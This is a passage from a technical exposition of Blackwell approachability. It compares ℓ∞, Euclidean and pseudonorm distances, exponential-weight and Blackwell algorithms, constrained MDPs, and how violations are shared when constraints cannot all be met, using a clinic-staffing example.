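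A generator doesn't have to contain 0. For the orthant, we can require the weights to sum to exactly 1, which changes the measure from max(0, maxᵢ zᵢ) to maxᵢ zᵢ. The point (−0.1, −0.2) is in the orthant, so its distance is 0 in every norm, but this measure equals −0.1, which shows that the learner satisfies the tightest constraint by 0.1. To get the ℓ∞ distance from an optimizer whose weights sum to 1, we can add a dummy constraint whose loss is always 0. The weight on the dummy constraint is 1 minus the total weight on the others.

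Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2023), in *Pseudonorm Approachability and Applications to Regret Minimization*, replaced the norm with a pseudonorm. Their pseudonorm is a nonnegative function f that satisfies f(0) = 0, f(αz) = α·f(z) for every α ≥ 0, and the triangle inequality f(z + z′) ≤ f(z) + f(z′). Unlike a norm, it may take different values at z and −z, and it may be zero at points other than the origin.

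Such functions are natural when errors on one side matter more. Let z be the average overload of a single service, with spare capacity counted as negative, and suppose the target is exactly 0. If overload has weight 1 and spare capacity has weight 0.2, then f(z) is z for positive z and −0.2z for negative z. So f is 0.3 for an overload of 0.3 and 0.06 for the same amount of spare capacity. A norm can't weight the two sides differently because it gives z and −z the same value.

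In place of the dual ball, Dann and colleagues use the dual set of all θ with ⟨θ, x⟩ ≤ f(x) for every x. For the overload example this is the interval from −0.2 to 1. They prove that for any closed convex S,

smallest value of f(z − s) over s in S = largest value of ⟨θ, z⟩ − h_S(θ) over the dual set.

Their proof uses Fenchel duality to turn the minimum of a sum of two convex functions into a maximum involving their conjugates. The conjugate of f at θ is the largest value of ⟨θ, x⟩ − f(x) over all x. If θ is in the dual set, this value is 0, attained at x = 0. Otherwise some x makes the expression positive, and scaling up that x makes it grow without limit. So the maximum is restricted to θ in the dual set, where the conjugate of f adds nothing. The second function is 0 on S and infinite elsewhere, which keeps s inside S, and its conjugate is h_S. The algorithm and the regret argument then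 carry over, with the dual set in place of the dual ball.

The worst violation, f(z) = max(0, max zᵢ), fits this description in two ways. It is the ℓ∞ distance from z to the orthant, and because f is a pseudonorm, it is also the pseudodistance from z to the point 0. The dual set of f consists of the nonnegative weights that sum to at most 1, the same weights as before. So the optimizer works with the same set of directions whether the target or the measure allows negative losses.

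Dann and colleagues use this freedom to reduce the dimension. If the learner's action has n coordinates and the adversary's has m, every loss is a weighted sum of the nm products pᵢyⱼ. The averages of these products therefore determine the worst violation, however many losses there are. Let vₖ be the vector of weights for loss k. Then the pseudonorm f(x) = max(0, maxₖ ⟨vₖ, x⟩), applied to the vector of average products, equals the ℓ∞ distance in the original problem. Its dual set is the convex hull of the vectors vₖ and the origin. The lemma in the paper omits the origin, which the maximum with 0 requires. The optimizer then works in nm dimensions even if d is much larger, but it must still be able to optimize over that convex hull.

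## Many constraints that must all hold

Suppose the learner has d constraints to satisfy. In every round each constraint produces a loss between −1 and 1, and the learner wants all d average losses to end up at or below zero, so the target is the nonpositive orthant. The learner has a halfspace oracle for this target. The clinic has three constraints, but a hospital network that staffs its wards the same way might have a thousand.

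### What each distance guarantees

The ℓ∞ distance from the average loss vector to the orthant is the largest violation, so it is at most ε exactly when no average loss exceeds ε. It does not limit how many constraints are violated, so at a distance of 0.05, a thousand constraints could all be violated by 0.05.

The Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared violations. It is never smaller than the worst violation, so if the distance is at most ε, every violation is too. A Euclidean bound of ε is stronger than a bound of ε on the worst violation because it also limits how many violations can be close to ε. For example, if the distance is 0.05, at most four constraints can be violated by 0.025 or more, because four squares of 0.025 already add up to 0.05².

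The Euclidean distance can exceed the worst violation by a factor of up to √d. With a thousand constraints, a Euclidean distance of 1 may come from one constraint violated by 1 or from a thousand constraints violated by about 0.032 each. A manager who can tolerate violations of 0.032 but not of 1 can't tell these cases apart from the distance. For fixed d, the Euclidean distance and the worst violation go to zero together, so the difference matters only over a finite number of rounds, but every learner runs for a finite number of rounds.

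People often report the root-mean-square violation instead, which is the Euclidean distance divided by √d. A small root-mean-square violation doesn't guarantee that each constraint is close to being satisfied. If it is 0.01 over 10,000 constraints, the squared violations add up to 10,000 · 0.0001 = 1, so one constraint may have an average loss of 1, which means it was violated as badly as possible in every round. The Euclidean distance in this case is 1, which is large enough to indicate a possible problem.

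### Copies and units

Suppose the clinic's average loss is again (0.2, 0.1, −0.3), but three insurers each demand a phone constraint, so the list contains the same constraint three times. The worst violation is still 0.2. The Euclidean distance rises from about 0.224 to √(0.04 + 0.03), or about 0.265, although nothing has changed for the patients. In general, k copies of a constraint contribute as much to the Euclidean distance as a single constraint with √k times the violation.

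The copies also change what Blackwell's algorithm does. Its weights are the positive average losses, so the front desk has weight 0.2 and the phones have a total weight of 3 · 0.1 = 0.3. The manager now sends the whole staff to the phones, even though the front desk is twice as overloaded.

Copies also affect exponential weights, but the effect fades. If a constraint has total loss L so far, its weight is proportional to exp(ηL), where η is the step size. Together, k copies have weight k·exp(ηL) = exp(η(L + (ln k)/η)), as if a single constraint had started the game with an extra loss of (ln k)/η. With η = √(ln d/T), this extra loss adds at most √(ln d/T) to the average after T rounds. In Blackwell's algorithm, the copies multiply the weight by k throughout the game.

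Neither norm corrects for a bad choice of units. If the manager measures the phone overload in minutes and everything else in hours, the phone loss becomes 60 times larger and will dominate either distance. Dividing every loss by its largest possible size puts all of them between −1 and 1, but violations of equal size may still differ in seriousness. The learner still has to choose the tolerances, as in the earlier example with ratios of violation to tolerance.

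Rescaling can also be a deliberate way to favor some constraints. *Time-Dependent Blackwell Approachability and Application to Absorbing Games* (2023) studies Blackwell's algorithm with an inner product that may change from round to round, and derives a separate guarantee for each coordinate of the orthant. In the simplest case, the inner product has fixed positive weights wᵢ, and Blackwell's argument bounds the average loss of constraint i by √(W/(wᵢT)), where W is the sum of the weights. With a thousand equally weighted constraints, each bound is √(1000/T). If one constraint has weight 999 and the others have weight 1, its bound falls to √(2/T), while the bound for the others rises only to √(1998/T).

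### How many rounds each method needs

The general bound from the previous section was 2M·√(Δ/(K·T)). For the worst violation, the directions are lists of weights that sum to 1, and the regularizer is negative entropy. Its range is Δ = ln d, its curvature constant is K = 1 in the ℓ1 norm, and M = 1 because no loss is larger than 1 in absolute value. The worst violation after T rounds is therefore at most

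2√(ln d/T).

The bound for Blackwell's algorithm depends on the Euclidean length of the loss vectors, which can be √d, so the bound is √(d/T). It applies to the Euclidean distance and hence also to the worst violation. To guarantee a worst violation of at most ε, the learner needs 4·ln d/ε² rounds with entropy and d/ε² rounds with Blackwell's algorithm. If the learner knows T in advance, it can use a fixed step size, and the same analysis improves the entropy bound to √(2·ln d/T), which halves the number of rounds needed with entropy. For ε = 0.05, the numbers of rounds are roughly as follows.

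| Constraints d | Blackwell | Entropy | Entropy, T known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 800 | 1,110 | 550 |
| 8 | 3,200 | 3,330 | 1,660 |
| 9 | 3,600 | 3,520 | 1,760 |
| 100 | 40,000 | 7,400 | 3,700 |
| 1,000 | 400,000 | 11,000 | 5,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 400 million | 22,000 | 11,000 |

For a learner who has a thousand constraints and decides once an hour, 11,000 rounds take about 15 months and 400,000 rounds about 46 years. With eight constraints or fewer, Blackwell's algorithm has the better bound unless the learner knows T. Such comparisons are sensitive to the constant in the bound, and a published bound of 4√(ln d/T), given below, would put the crossover at 68 constraints instead of 9.

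Vianney Perchet obtained the logarithmic dependence on d in *Exponential Weight Approachability, Applications to Calibration and Regret Minimization* (2015), whereas Blackwell's classic strategy has a polynomial one. The result covers product sets, which restrict each coordinate separately, such as the orthant or a box that keeps every coordinate between a lower and an upper limit. A box has 2d one-sided constraints, so its bound has ln(2d) in place of ln d.

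A short proof shows where the logarithm comes from. It simplifies an argument by Lee, Noarov and colleagues (2022), in *Online Minimax Multiobjective Optimization*. Let Lᵢ be the total loss of constraint i so far, and let

Φ = exp(ηL₁) + … + exp(ηL_d), with η between 0 and 1.

If the next round has losses uᵢ, the inequality eˣ ≤ 1 + x + x², which holds for x between −1 and 1, gives

new Φ ≤ (1 + η²)·Φ + η·Σ exp(ηLᵢ)·uᵢ.

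The learner gives the oracle weights proportional to exp(ηLᵢ), so the last sum is at most zero. Since Φ starts at d, after T rounds it is at most d·(1 + η²)ᵀ, which is at most d·exp(η²T). No single term exp(ηLᵢ) exceeds Φ, so taking logarithms shows that every total loss is at most (ln d)/η + ηT. With η = √(ln d/T), this is 2√(T·ln d), and dividing by T gives the bound. (The step size must be at most 1, so T must be at least ln d.)

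In Blackwell's proof the oracle also removes the term that could grow out of control, but the remaining terms differ. With squares, each of the d constraints can add 1 to the squared length in every round, whereas with exponentials a round multiplies Φ by at most 1 + η², however many constraints there are. The number d affects only the starting value of Φ, and it enters the result only through its logarithm.

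Lee and colleagues allow a different game in every round and compare the losses with a benchmark that also changes, which makes their constant larger. For losses between −1 and 1, their bound on the total is 4√(T·ln d). They point out that a bound of order √(T·ln d) is the best possible for regret against d fixed actions. Since this regret is a special case of the worst violation, no algorithm can remove the logarithm for all games.

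Coin flips illustrate both rates. If every coordinate is +1 or −1 with equal probability in each round, the average vector after T rounds has a Euclidean length of about √(d/T), but its largest coordinate is only about √(2·ln d/T). Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2010), in *Online Learning: Beyond Regret*, connect such averages to approachability in general norms, including in infinitely many dimensions. They prove that the response condition is enough for approachability whenever averages of such mean-zero random vectors converge to zero in the chosen norm, even if each round's distribution depends on the past. They also prove that this convergence is necessary for the result.

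### Is Blackwell's algorithm really slower?

The numbers in the table are upper bounds, so the 400,000 rounds might reflect a weak proof and not a slow algorithm.

*Geometry, Computation, and Optimality in Stochastic Optimization* (2019) gives a lower bound for online linear optimization, the subproblem of choosing directions, when the points lie in the ℓ1 ball and the loss coefficients are between −1 and 1. For every method with a quadratic regularizer, including Euclidean gradient descent and its rescaled versions, some sequence of losses makes the regret per round at least of order √(d/T). Mirror descent with a suitable non-quadratic regularizer achieves order √(ln d/T) on the same problem, so the gap in that setting comes from the methods themselves. This doesn't settle the question for approachability, because the distance to the target can be much smaller than the regret per round,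 as the previous section showed, and because Blackwell's algorithm chooses directions from the Euclidean ball, not the ℓ1 ball.

A game with copied constraints settles it. Take the game from the previous section in which the learner picks p between 0 and 1, the adversary picks y between −1 and 1, and the loss vector is ((1 − p)y, −py). Now list the second constraint d − 1 times. Let A be the total loss of the first constraint and C the total loss of each copy. As long as neither is negative, Blackwell's algorithm weights the constraints in proportion to these totals, and the weighted loss is proportional to

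[A(1 − p) − (d − 1)·C·p]·y.

As before, the learner must make the bracketed term zero, so it plays p = A/(A + (d − 1)C). After a few rounds, the adversary can reach a state with A > 0 and C = 0. From then on, it plays in pairs of rounds.

1. Since C = 0, the learner plays p = 1. The adversary plays y = −s for some s between 0 and 1. The first constraint has no loss, and the total of every copy rises to s.
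2. The learner now plays p = A/(A + (d − 1)s). The adversary plays a positive y that is just large enough to bring the copies back to 0. This adds (d − 1)s²/A to the total of the first constraint.

The adversary chooses the largest s that keeps y at most 1 in the second step. Once A is much larger than d, this s is close to 1, so A² grows by about 2(d − 1) in every pair of rounds. After T rounds, A is about √((d − 1)T), and the average violation of the first constraint is about √((d − 1)/T), which is almost exactly Blackwell's upper bound.

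With a thousand constraints, Blackwell's algorithm violates the first constraint by about 0.19 after 11,000 rounds and by about 0.046 after 400,000. In the same game, exponential weights guarantee a violation of at most 0.05 after about 11,000 rounds, whatever the adversary does. A better analysis of Blackwell's algorithm therefore could not remove this gap for all games.

A careful learner would delete the copies, but if each copy is multiplied by a slightly different factor close to 1, no two constraints are identical and the adversary's strategy works almost as well. Long lists of similar constraints are common in practice, for example when many constraints measure the same underlying demand.

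In the clinic example, however, Blackwell's Euclidean algorithm has the better guarantee, even though the manager cares about the ℓ∞ distance. With d services, the loss vector is y − p, where y and p each list nonnegative shares that sum to 1. Its squared length is at most 2, however large d is, because a day's staff and demand can't be large at every service at once. Blackwell's bound is therefore √(2/T). A hospital network with a thousand wards needs 800 rounds to guarantee a worst violation of at most 0.05, compared with 11,000 under the entropy bound.

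In the reverse combination, the learner chooses weights that sum to 1, so that the optimizer directly minimizes the worst violation, but uses the squared Euclidean norm as regularizer. For loss vectors of length √d, the general bound is then √(2d/T), which is no better than Blackwell's. Getting a logarithmic dependence on d for the worst violation also requires a regularizer that suits the losses.

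The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) compares the two regularizers for optimization over such weights. Up to constants, the entropy bound is between √(ln d/d) and √(ln d) times the Euclidean one. The ratio is smallest when all d losses are of similar size in every round, and largest when only one constraint has a nonzero loss. In the second case the loss vector is short, so the learner doesn't need the protection that entropy provides and gets a larger bound by using it.

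Between these extremes, a third regularizer may be better than both. *Block-Norm Geometries for Online Mirror Descent with Sparse Losses* (2026) gives an example in which only about ln d of the d coefficients are nonzero in each round. In this example, Euclidean steps have regret of at least order √(T·ln d), and the standard entropy bound is of the same order. A regularizer based on a block norm, which treats groups of coordinates as units, achieves order (ln ln d)·√T. The advantage is mainly theoretical at ordinary sizes. For d = 1,000, ln ln d is about 1.9 and √(ln d) is about 2.6, ignoring constants.

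*Rate-Preserving Reductions for Blackwell Approachability* (2024) studies the best constant for each game separately. It defines the approachability loss as the largest total loss over a set of constraints, which may be infinite, and the rate of a game as the limit of the best achievable worst-case loss divided by √T. An optimal algorithm has a loss of this rate times √T, plus a term that grows more slowly. Listing a constraint twice doesn't change the rate, which depends on the constraints as a set, but it does increase √d and √(ln d), which grow with the length of the list.

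### Polytopes: violation and distance

Many targets are polytopes rather than orthants, where a polytope is a set defined by finitely many linear inequalities. Let S be the set of all x with ⟨αⱼ, x⟩ ≤ βⱼ for j = 1, …, m. For every loss vector u, the learner can compute the m constraint values ⟨αⱼ, u⟩ − βⱼ. These values are affine in u, so their averages are the constraint values of the average loss vector. The learner can therefore treat the constraint values as a new loss vector with m coordinates and steer its average into the nonpositive orthant.

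The ℓ∞ distance in this new problem is the worst violation of the m inequalities. It can be larger or smaller than the ℓ∞ distance from the original point to the polytope.

- **The violation can be larger.** Let S be the set of points in the plane with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. At (1, 1) the violation is 2, but the ℓ∞ distance to S is only 1, because subtracting 1 from both coordinates leads to the origin.
- **The distance can be larger.** Let S be the thin wedge |x₂| ≤ 0.1·x₁, which is the set where x₂ − 0.1·x₁ ≤ 0 and −x₂ − 0.1·x₁ ≤ 0. At (−1, 0) both constraint values are 0.1, so the violation is 0.1. But every point of the wedge has x₁ ≥ 0, so the distance is 1.

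By Hölder's inequality, the violation is at most the ℓ∞ distance times the largest ℓ1 norm of any αⱼ, which is 2 in the first example. In the other direction, a 1952 theorem of Alan Hoffman bounds the distance by a constant times the violation, but the constant depends on the shape of the polytope. For a wedge with slope 0.001 instead of 0.1, the constant is at least 1,000.

The formula for the distance as a maximum over directions explains the factor of 10 in the wedge. At (−1, 0) the maximizing direction is θ = (−1, 0), which is 5 times (−0.1, 1) plus 5 times (−0.1, −1). The two constraints therefore have a total weight of 10 in the distance, but can have a total weight of only 1 in the violation. A point can come close to satisfying two inequalities that nearly contradict each other and still be far from any solution.

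The right measure depends on what the inequalities stand for. If each one is a budget, only the size of the overrun matters, whatever the shape of S. If the average vector has to be close to an allowed vector, for example because someone will correct it by hand afterwards, the right measure is its distance from S.

Lee and colleagues prove bounds on the violation with explicit constants when the learner mixes over a finite set of actions, the target is a polytope with m inequalities, and the response condition holds. They normalize the problem so that every αⱼ has norm at most 1, every loss vector has dual norm at most 1, and every βⱼ lies between −1 and 1. Then the expected worst excess over the m inequalities is at most ε from round 64·ln m/ε² on. With probability at least 1 − δ, the worst excess after T rounds is at most 16√(ln(m/δ)/T).

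Under this normalization, ⟨αⱼ, u⟩ lies between −1 and 1, so the constraint values lie between −2 and 2, which doubles the bound of 4√(ln m/T) to 8√(ln m/T). Setting this equal to ε gives T = 64 ln m/ε², which explains the factor 64. For a thousand inequalities and ε = 0.05, the theorem requires about 177,000 rounds, far more than the 11,000 in the table, though both depend on the number of constraints only through its logarithm.

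Lee and colleagues call the guarantee dimension-independent because the dimension of the loss vectors does not appear in the bound, but the number of inequalities, m, may depend on it. The ℓ1 ball in n dimensions has 2ⁿ faces, so ln m is about 0.69n, and the number of rounds again grows in proportion to the dimension. They also call the guarantee equivalent to Perchet's result for the orthant, an equivalence that concerns the vector of constraint values. The violation equals the ℓ∞ distance to the set for Perchet's product sets, but not for the wedge, where the theorem with ε = 0.1 could leave the average at (−1, 0), at distance 1 from the target.

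### Constrained Markov decision processes

Dann and colleagues apply the ℓ∞ method to a reinforcement learning problem, in which an agent learns to act in a Markov decision process. At each step, the agent is in some state and chooses an action, and the state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. A rule for choosing actions is called a policy. Each step also produces d losses between 0 and 1. The task is to find a policy that keeps the expected total of every loss i over an episode of H steps within its limit cᵢ.

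To turn this into an approachability problem, Dann and colleagues describe a policy by the probability that it visits each state and takes each action there. The expected losses are linear in these probabilities. The learner's action in round t is a whole policy, and the loss vector contains the expected total losses minus the limits. The adversary has only one action, since the losses are the same in every episode. If some policy stays within all the limits, the orthant is approachable.

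The halfspace oracle is then an ordinary reinforcement learning method. Given weights θ, it looks for a policy that minimizes the single weighted loss. A policy that respects all the limits has a weighted excess of at most zero, so the best policy for the weighted loss does too. A second procedure estimates the new policy's d expected losses, and the exponential weights algorithm uses these estimates to update θ. After T rounds, the learner outputs a mixture that picks one of the T policies at random at the start of each episode.

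If the first procedure is within ε₀ of the best policy and the second errs by at most ε₁ in each coordinate, the worst violation of the mixture is at most of order

H·√(ln d/T) + ε₀ + 2ε₁.

An earlier method, from Sobhan Miryoosefi and colleagues in 2019, uses Euclidean approachability. Dann and colleagues calculate that its bound in the same setting is (H√d + ε₁)/√T + ε₀ + 2ε₁. The terms for the procedures' errors are nearly the same, but the main term grows with √d instead of √(ln d).

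Each round requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem, so extra rounds add substantial computation. Dann and colleagues mention fairness rules that require a policy to treat all protected groups similarly, with a constraint for each pair of groups. Fifty groups form 1,225 pairs, so limiting the difference in both directions takes 2,450 constraints. If the constants in the two bounds were equal, the ℓ∞ method would need about 300 times fewer rounds for the same guarantee on the worst violation.

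This again compares upper bounds. The game with copied constraints doesn't show whether the gap is real here, because its adversary reacts to the learner, while the losses in this problem are fixed. The Euclidean bound also limits the combined size of all violations, which the ℓ∞ bound does not. In both methods, the guarantee applies to the mixture, so a single policy in it may exceed a limit in every episode where the agent uses it, as long as the other policies compensate.

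## Constraints that cannot all be met

Suppose the demand on the clinic grows to 1.3 times what its staff can handle. The three losses now add up to 0.3 every day, so no staffing plan keeps all of them at or below zero, and the nonpositive orthant is no longer approachable. When a target is approachable, the norm affects only how fast the average approaches it. Here some constraints must stay violated, and the norm also determines which ones and by how much.

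### The smallest enlargement

Let S(ε) be the set of all points whose distance from S, in the chosen norm, is at most ε. This set is closed and convex if S is, so Blackwell's theorem applies to it. By the response condition, S(ε) is approachable exactly when the learner can answer every y with some p that brings u(p, y) within ε of S. The smallest such ε is therefore

ε\* = max over y of min over p of dist(u(p, y), S),

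a formula that Mannor, Perchet and Stoltz (2016), in *Approachability in Unknown Games*, give for all ℓp norms. No learner can do better, because the adversary can play the maximizing y in every round.

In the overbooked clinic, the worst case is a day when all 1.3 of demand falls on one service. The manager assigns all staff to it and is still 0.3 short. On any other day the manager can avoid overstaffing any service, so the overloads add up to 0.3 and no single overload exceeds 0.3. Hence ε\* = 0.3 under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

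A manager who has only one day, and must commit before seeing the demand, faces the single-round value, in which the minimum over p comes first:

min over p of max over y of dist(u(p, y), S).

Splitting the staff evenly is the best plan, and the worst overload is then 1.3 − 1/3, or about 0.97. The two values differ because Sion's theorem requires a function that is concave in y, but the distance is convex in y.

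For a fixed direction θ, however, the minimum and maximum do change places, which gives a second formula:

ε\* = max over θ in the dual ball of [min over p of max over y of ⟨θ, u(p, y)⟩ − h_S(θ)].

So ε\* is how far the learner misses the target in the hardest of the scalar games. The algorithm from the earlier sections needs no change. If the oracle returns the minimax action for each θₜ, the learner misses the scalar target by at most ε\* per round, and the distance to S after T rounds is at most ε\* + R_T/T.

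The learner can achieve this without knowing ε\*, which can be very hard to compute. Mannor and colleagues cite a proof that deciding whether a set is approachable is NP-hard even when the set is a single point. The algorithm gets as close as the game allows, but the learner doesn't find out whether the remaining distance was avoidable.

### The shape of the enlarged target

Under ℓ∞, enlarging the orthant by ε gives the set of vectors whose coordinates are all at most ε, which is still d separate constraints, each with slack ε.

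Under ℓ2, the enlarged set contains the vectors whose positive part has length at most ε, and its corner is round. With two constraints and ε = 0.5, the violations (0.5, 0) and (0.3, 0.4) are acceptable but (0.4, 0.4) is not. How far one constraint may be violated depends on the other, so the set can no longer be described by a separate relaxed limit for each constraint. Under ℓ1, a flat face cuts off the corner, and the violations may sum to at most ε.

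### Who bears the violation

Let the learner choose x between 0 and 1, let the adversary have only one action, and let the loss vector be

u(x) = (1 − x, x, x, x, x).

The first constraint holds only at x = 1 and the other four only at x = 0. Since the adversary has no choice to make, the single-round value equals ε\*, and the learner can play the same x in every round.

- **ℓ∞** minimizes the larger of 1 − x and x, so x = 0.5.
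- **ℓ2** minimizes (1 − x)² + 4x². The derivative is zero when 1 − x = 4x, so x = 0.2.
- **ℓ1** minimizes (1 − x) + 4x = 1 + 3x, so x = 0.

| Norm | x | First violation | Each of the other four | Worst violation | Euclidean distance | Total violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.118 | 2.5 |
| ℓ2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.894 | 1.6 |
| ℓ1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

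With m copies of x instead of four, the ℓ2 choice is x = 1/(m + 1), which violates the first constraint by m/(m + 1). For m = 99 the violation is 0.99, so the learner almost ignores the first constraint. The ℓ∞ choice is x = 0.5 for every m. For 2 < p < ∞, the ℓp choice lies between these two. For any finite p above 1, the ratio of the first violation to each of the others is m^(1/(p−1)), so with m = 4 and p = 3 the learner plays x = 1/3 and violates the first constraint by 2/3.

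The maximizing direction θ explains these choices, since it gives each violation a weight equal to the rate at which the distance grows as that violation increases. Under ℓ1 every violated constraint has the same weight, so lowering one violation never justifies raising four others by the same amount. Under ℓ2 the weight is proportional to the violation. At x = 0.2 the first constraint's weight is proportional to 0.8 and the other four weights to 0.2 each, which also total 0.8, so the learner gains nothing by moving. Under ℓ∞ only the worst violation has any weight, so reducing the others cannot make up for an increase in it.

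There is a good case for ℓ1 and ℓ2 in this example. Suppose the coordinates are harms to a hundred different people. With m = 99, the ℓ∞ choice harms each of them by 0.5, for a total of 50, while the ℓ1 choice harms one person by 1. The ℓ1 choice doubles the worst harm but reduces the total by a factor of 50, and if the harms are minutes in a waiting room, most people would probably accept that. They might not if that one person's limit is a right, or if a harm of 1 is far more than twice as bad as a harm of 0.5. And if the other 99 coordinates are the same phone constraint listed for 99 insurers, the total of 50 counts one harm 99 times. The loss vectors are identical in all these cases, so the learner has to decide which case applies before choosing a norm.

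Work on fair allocation uses the same two endpoints. *A Parametric, Second-Order Cone Representable Model of Fairness for Decision-Making Problems* (2024) identifies p = 1 with the utilitarian criterion and p = ∞ with the min-max criterion. *Fairly Extreme* (2023) uses ℓp norms to share out power cuts in an electricity network, and finds that a larger p does not always produce a fairer result on standard fairness indices. The price of fairness did not change monotonically with p in 5,166 of 9,765 scenarios, and in some scenarios it was prohibitive.

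A safe compromise does not always exist. *Provably Small Portfolios for Multiobjective Optimization with Application to Subsidized Facility Location* (2025) constructs a set of vectors in which the best vector is different for each whole number p up to a chosen limit. The best vector for one p is not within any constant factor of the best for another.

Under the ℓ∞ distance, a learner who can't reduce the worst violation also has no reason to reduce the others. A leximax rule avoids this by minimizing the worst violation first, then the second worst, and so on. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) presents a model with a parameter that moves the solution from purely utilitarian to purely leximax.

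A learner can also postpone the choice of norm and first work out which combinations of violations are attainable. Chzhen, Giraud and Stoltz (2021), in *A Unified Approach to Fair Online Learning via Blackwell Approachability*, do this for forecasts about people from two groups. The goals are calibration within each group, so that events forecast at 30% happen about 30% of the time, and demographic parity, so that the average forecast is the same for both groups. If the event happens to 60% of one group and 40% of the other, the groups' average forecasts differ by 0.2 under calibration, so the two calibration errors and the parity gap must add up to at least 0.2. Chzhen and colleagues give a condition for when such goals are compatible and, when they are not, use approachability to trace the best possible trade-off.

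### When the learner does not know what is attainable

The slack ε\* is a worst-case figure. When the demand of 1.3 is spread evenly every day, the manager can limit the overload to 0.1 at each service, but an average overload of (0.3, 0, 0) would still meet the guarantee. A tighter guarantee would depend on the adversary's actual choices.

Mannor and colleagues study this question in games where the learner doesn't know which loss vectors are possible. In each round the adversary picks a list with one loss vector for each of the learner's actions. The obvious benchmark is the slack in hindsight, the smallest distance to S that some fixed mixture of actions would have achieved against the average list. No learner can always match it, as an example with two tasks, two actions and the ℓ∞ distance to the orthant shows. The adversary has two lists:

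| List | Loss vector of action 1 | Loss vector of action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | (0, 5) |
| B | (4, 3) | (5, 0) |

If the adversary always plays list A, the slack in hindsight is 4, and only action 1 achieves it. A learner who wants to match the benchmark must therefore play action 1 almost all the time. After many rounds, the adversary switches to list B for the same number of rounds. By the end, the average list gives (2.5, 2.5) for action 2, so the slack in hindsight is 2.5. But the learner's average for the first half is about (3, 4), and even the best play in the second half leaves the first coordinate of the overall average at 3.5 or more. The adversary can repeat this forever, so the learner is repeatedly about 1 or more above the benchmark.

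A common fallback is to split the average list into pieces in the worst possible way and average the hindsight slacks of the pieces. The learner can always guarantee the resulting average, but in the example it is 4 for every average list. Playing action 1 in every round guarantees a slack between 3.5 and 4, so the fallback gives a weaker guarantee than a constant action.

Mannor and colleagues propose a target between these two. They fix a response rule, which gives the mixture the learner would play against any list known in advance. They split the average list into pieces, apply the rule to each piece, average the resulting loss vectors, and only then measure the distance to S. The largest distance over all splits is a slack that the learner can guarantee. If the rule minimizes the distance for each list, this slack is never larger than the fallback, because the distance of an average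 is at most the average of the distances. In the example, it is smaller for some average lists.

The algorithm plays in blocks of 1, 2, 3, … rounds. At the start of each block, the learner computes the difference between its total loss vector so far and the total that the response rule would have produced if the learner had known each earlier block's average list. Within the block, it runs an ordinary regret-minimizing algorithm on a scalar loss given by the inner product of this difference with the loss vector. The algorithm steers using Euclidean geometry and uses the preferred norm only in the response rule, which minimizes the worst violation when the distance is ℓ∞.

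The drawback is a slower rate, of order T^(−1/4). Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.05 takes 160,000 rounds, compared with 400 at a rate of T^(−1/2). Mannor and colleagues show that their proof method can't give a faster rate.

*Efficient Opportunistic Approachability* (Marinov, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the learner knows the game and has a response rule, but doesn't know how the adversary will restrict itself. If all the adversary's actions lie in some convex set Q, the average loss vector converges to the convex hull of the loss vectors that the rule produces against actions in Q, even though the learner is never told Q. If the learner could meet all the constraints against each action in Q, a distance-minimizing rule makes the average converge to the original target. In the overbooked clinic with evenly spread demand, a rule that minimizes the worst overload gives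 an average of 0.1 at each service.

An earlier algorithm for this problem relied on calibrated predictions of the adversary's actions, and the number of rounds it needed grew exponentially with the dimension of the adversary's action set. Marinov and colleagues achieve a rate of T^(−1/4) with an efficient algorithm and T^(−1/3) with one that may take exponential time. They reach the ideal 1/√T when the adversary's action set has at most two dimensions. This includes the clinic, because three demands with a fixed total have only two degrees of freedom. Whether an efficient algorithm can reach 1/√T in high dimensions is an open question.

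### When computing power is the obstacle

Even when a target is approachable in principle, the learner may be unable to compute the actions needed to approach it. Garber and Massalha (2025), in *Blackwell's Approachability with Approximation Algorithms*, consider learners who must solve an NP-hard problem in each round, such as finding the smallest set of nodes that touches every edge of a network. For many such problems, fast algorithms find a solution whose objective value is at most α times the minimum, for some fixed α above 1. All actions and losses in their setting are nonnegative.

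A learner who depends on an approximation algorithm may be unable to approach αS, the target with every point multiplied by α. In a small example, the learner picks x between 1 and α, the loss vector is (x, 1), and the target is the single point (1, 1). An algorithm that always returns x = α has the guaranteed ratio, but the learner then gets (α, 1) in every round. This is neither the target (1, 1) nor the scaled target (α, α), nor any point on the line between them.

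The outcome (α, 1) is nevertheless at least as good as (α, α) in both coordinates. Garber and Massalha therefore assume that a smaller loss is never worse for the learner, and take as their target the set of all vectors that are no larger than some point of αS in every coordinate. They prove that the learner can approach this set at a rate of 1/√T whenever S itself is approachable.

A steering direction can put negative costs on actions, but the approximation algorithm accepts only nonnegative costs. Garber and Massalha handle this with a procedure that returns two points. The first is fictitious and may lie outside the action set, but in the current direction it does as well as the best action in the enlarged problem, up to a small error. The second is a real action that is no larger than the fictitious point in any coordinate. The learner plays the real action and gives the optimizer the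 fictitious point's loss vector. The average of the fictitious loss vectors approaches αS, and the average of the real ones is at least as good in every coordinate.

The learner needs on the order of T² calls to the approximation algorithm over T rounds. If the learner can also access the adversary's action set only through an approximation algorithm, one that finds at least a fraction β of the maximum, the factor becomes α/β and the number of calls rises to order T³.

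Multiplying every limit by α gives each constraint slack proportional to its limit, whereas adding ε gives every constraint the same slack. If the target allows average losses of up to 10 and 1 on two constraints, and α = 2, the relaxed limits are 20 and 2, so the slack is 10 on the first constraint and 1 on the second. The target remains a list of separate constraints, as under ℓ∞.

### The Blackwell winner

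Some choices happen only once, so the learner can't compensate later for a bad round. *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues, 2021) uses the single-round value to define the best of several options that people compare on k criteria. For two random mixtures of the options, π and π′, the score vector lists the probability that people prefer π to π′ on each criterion. The target S contains the acceptable score vectors, for example those with at least 0.4 on both comfort and speed. The distance from the score vector to S depends on the rival π′, and the Blackwell winner is the mixture π whose largest distance over all rivals is smallest.

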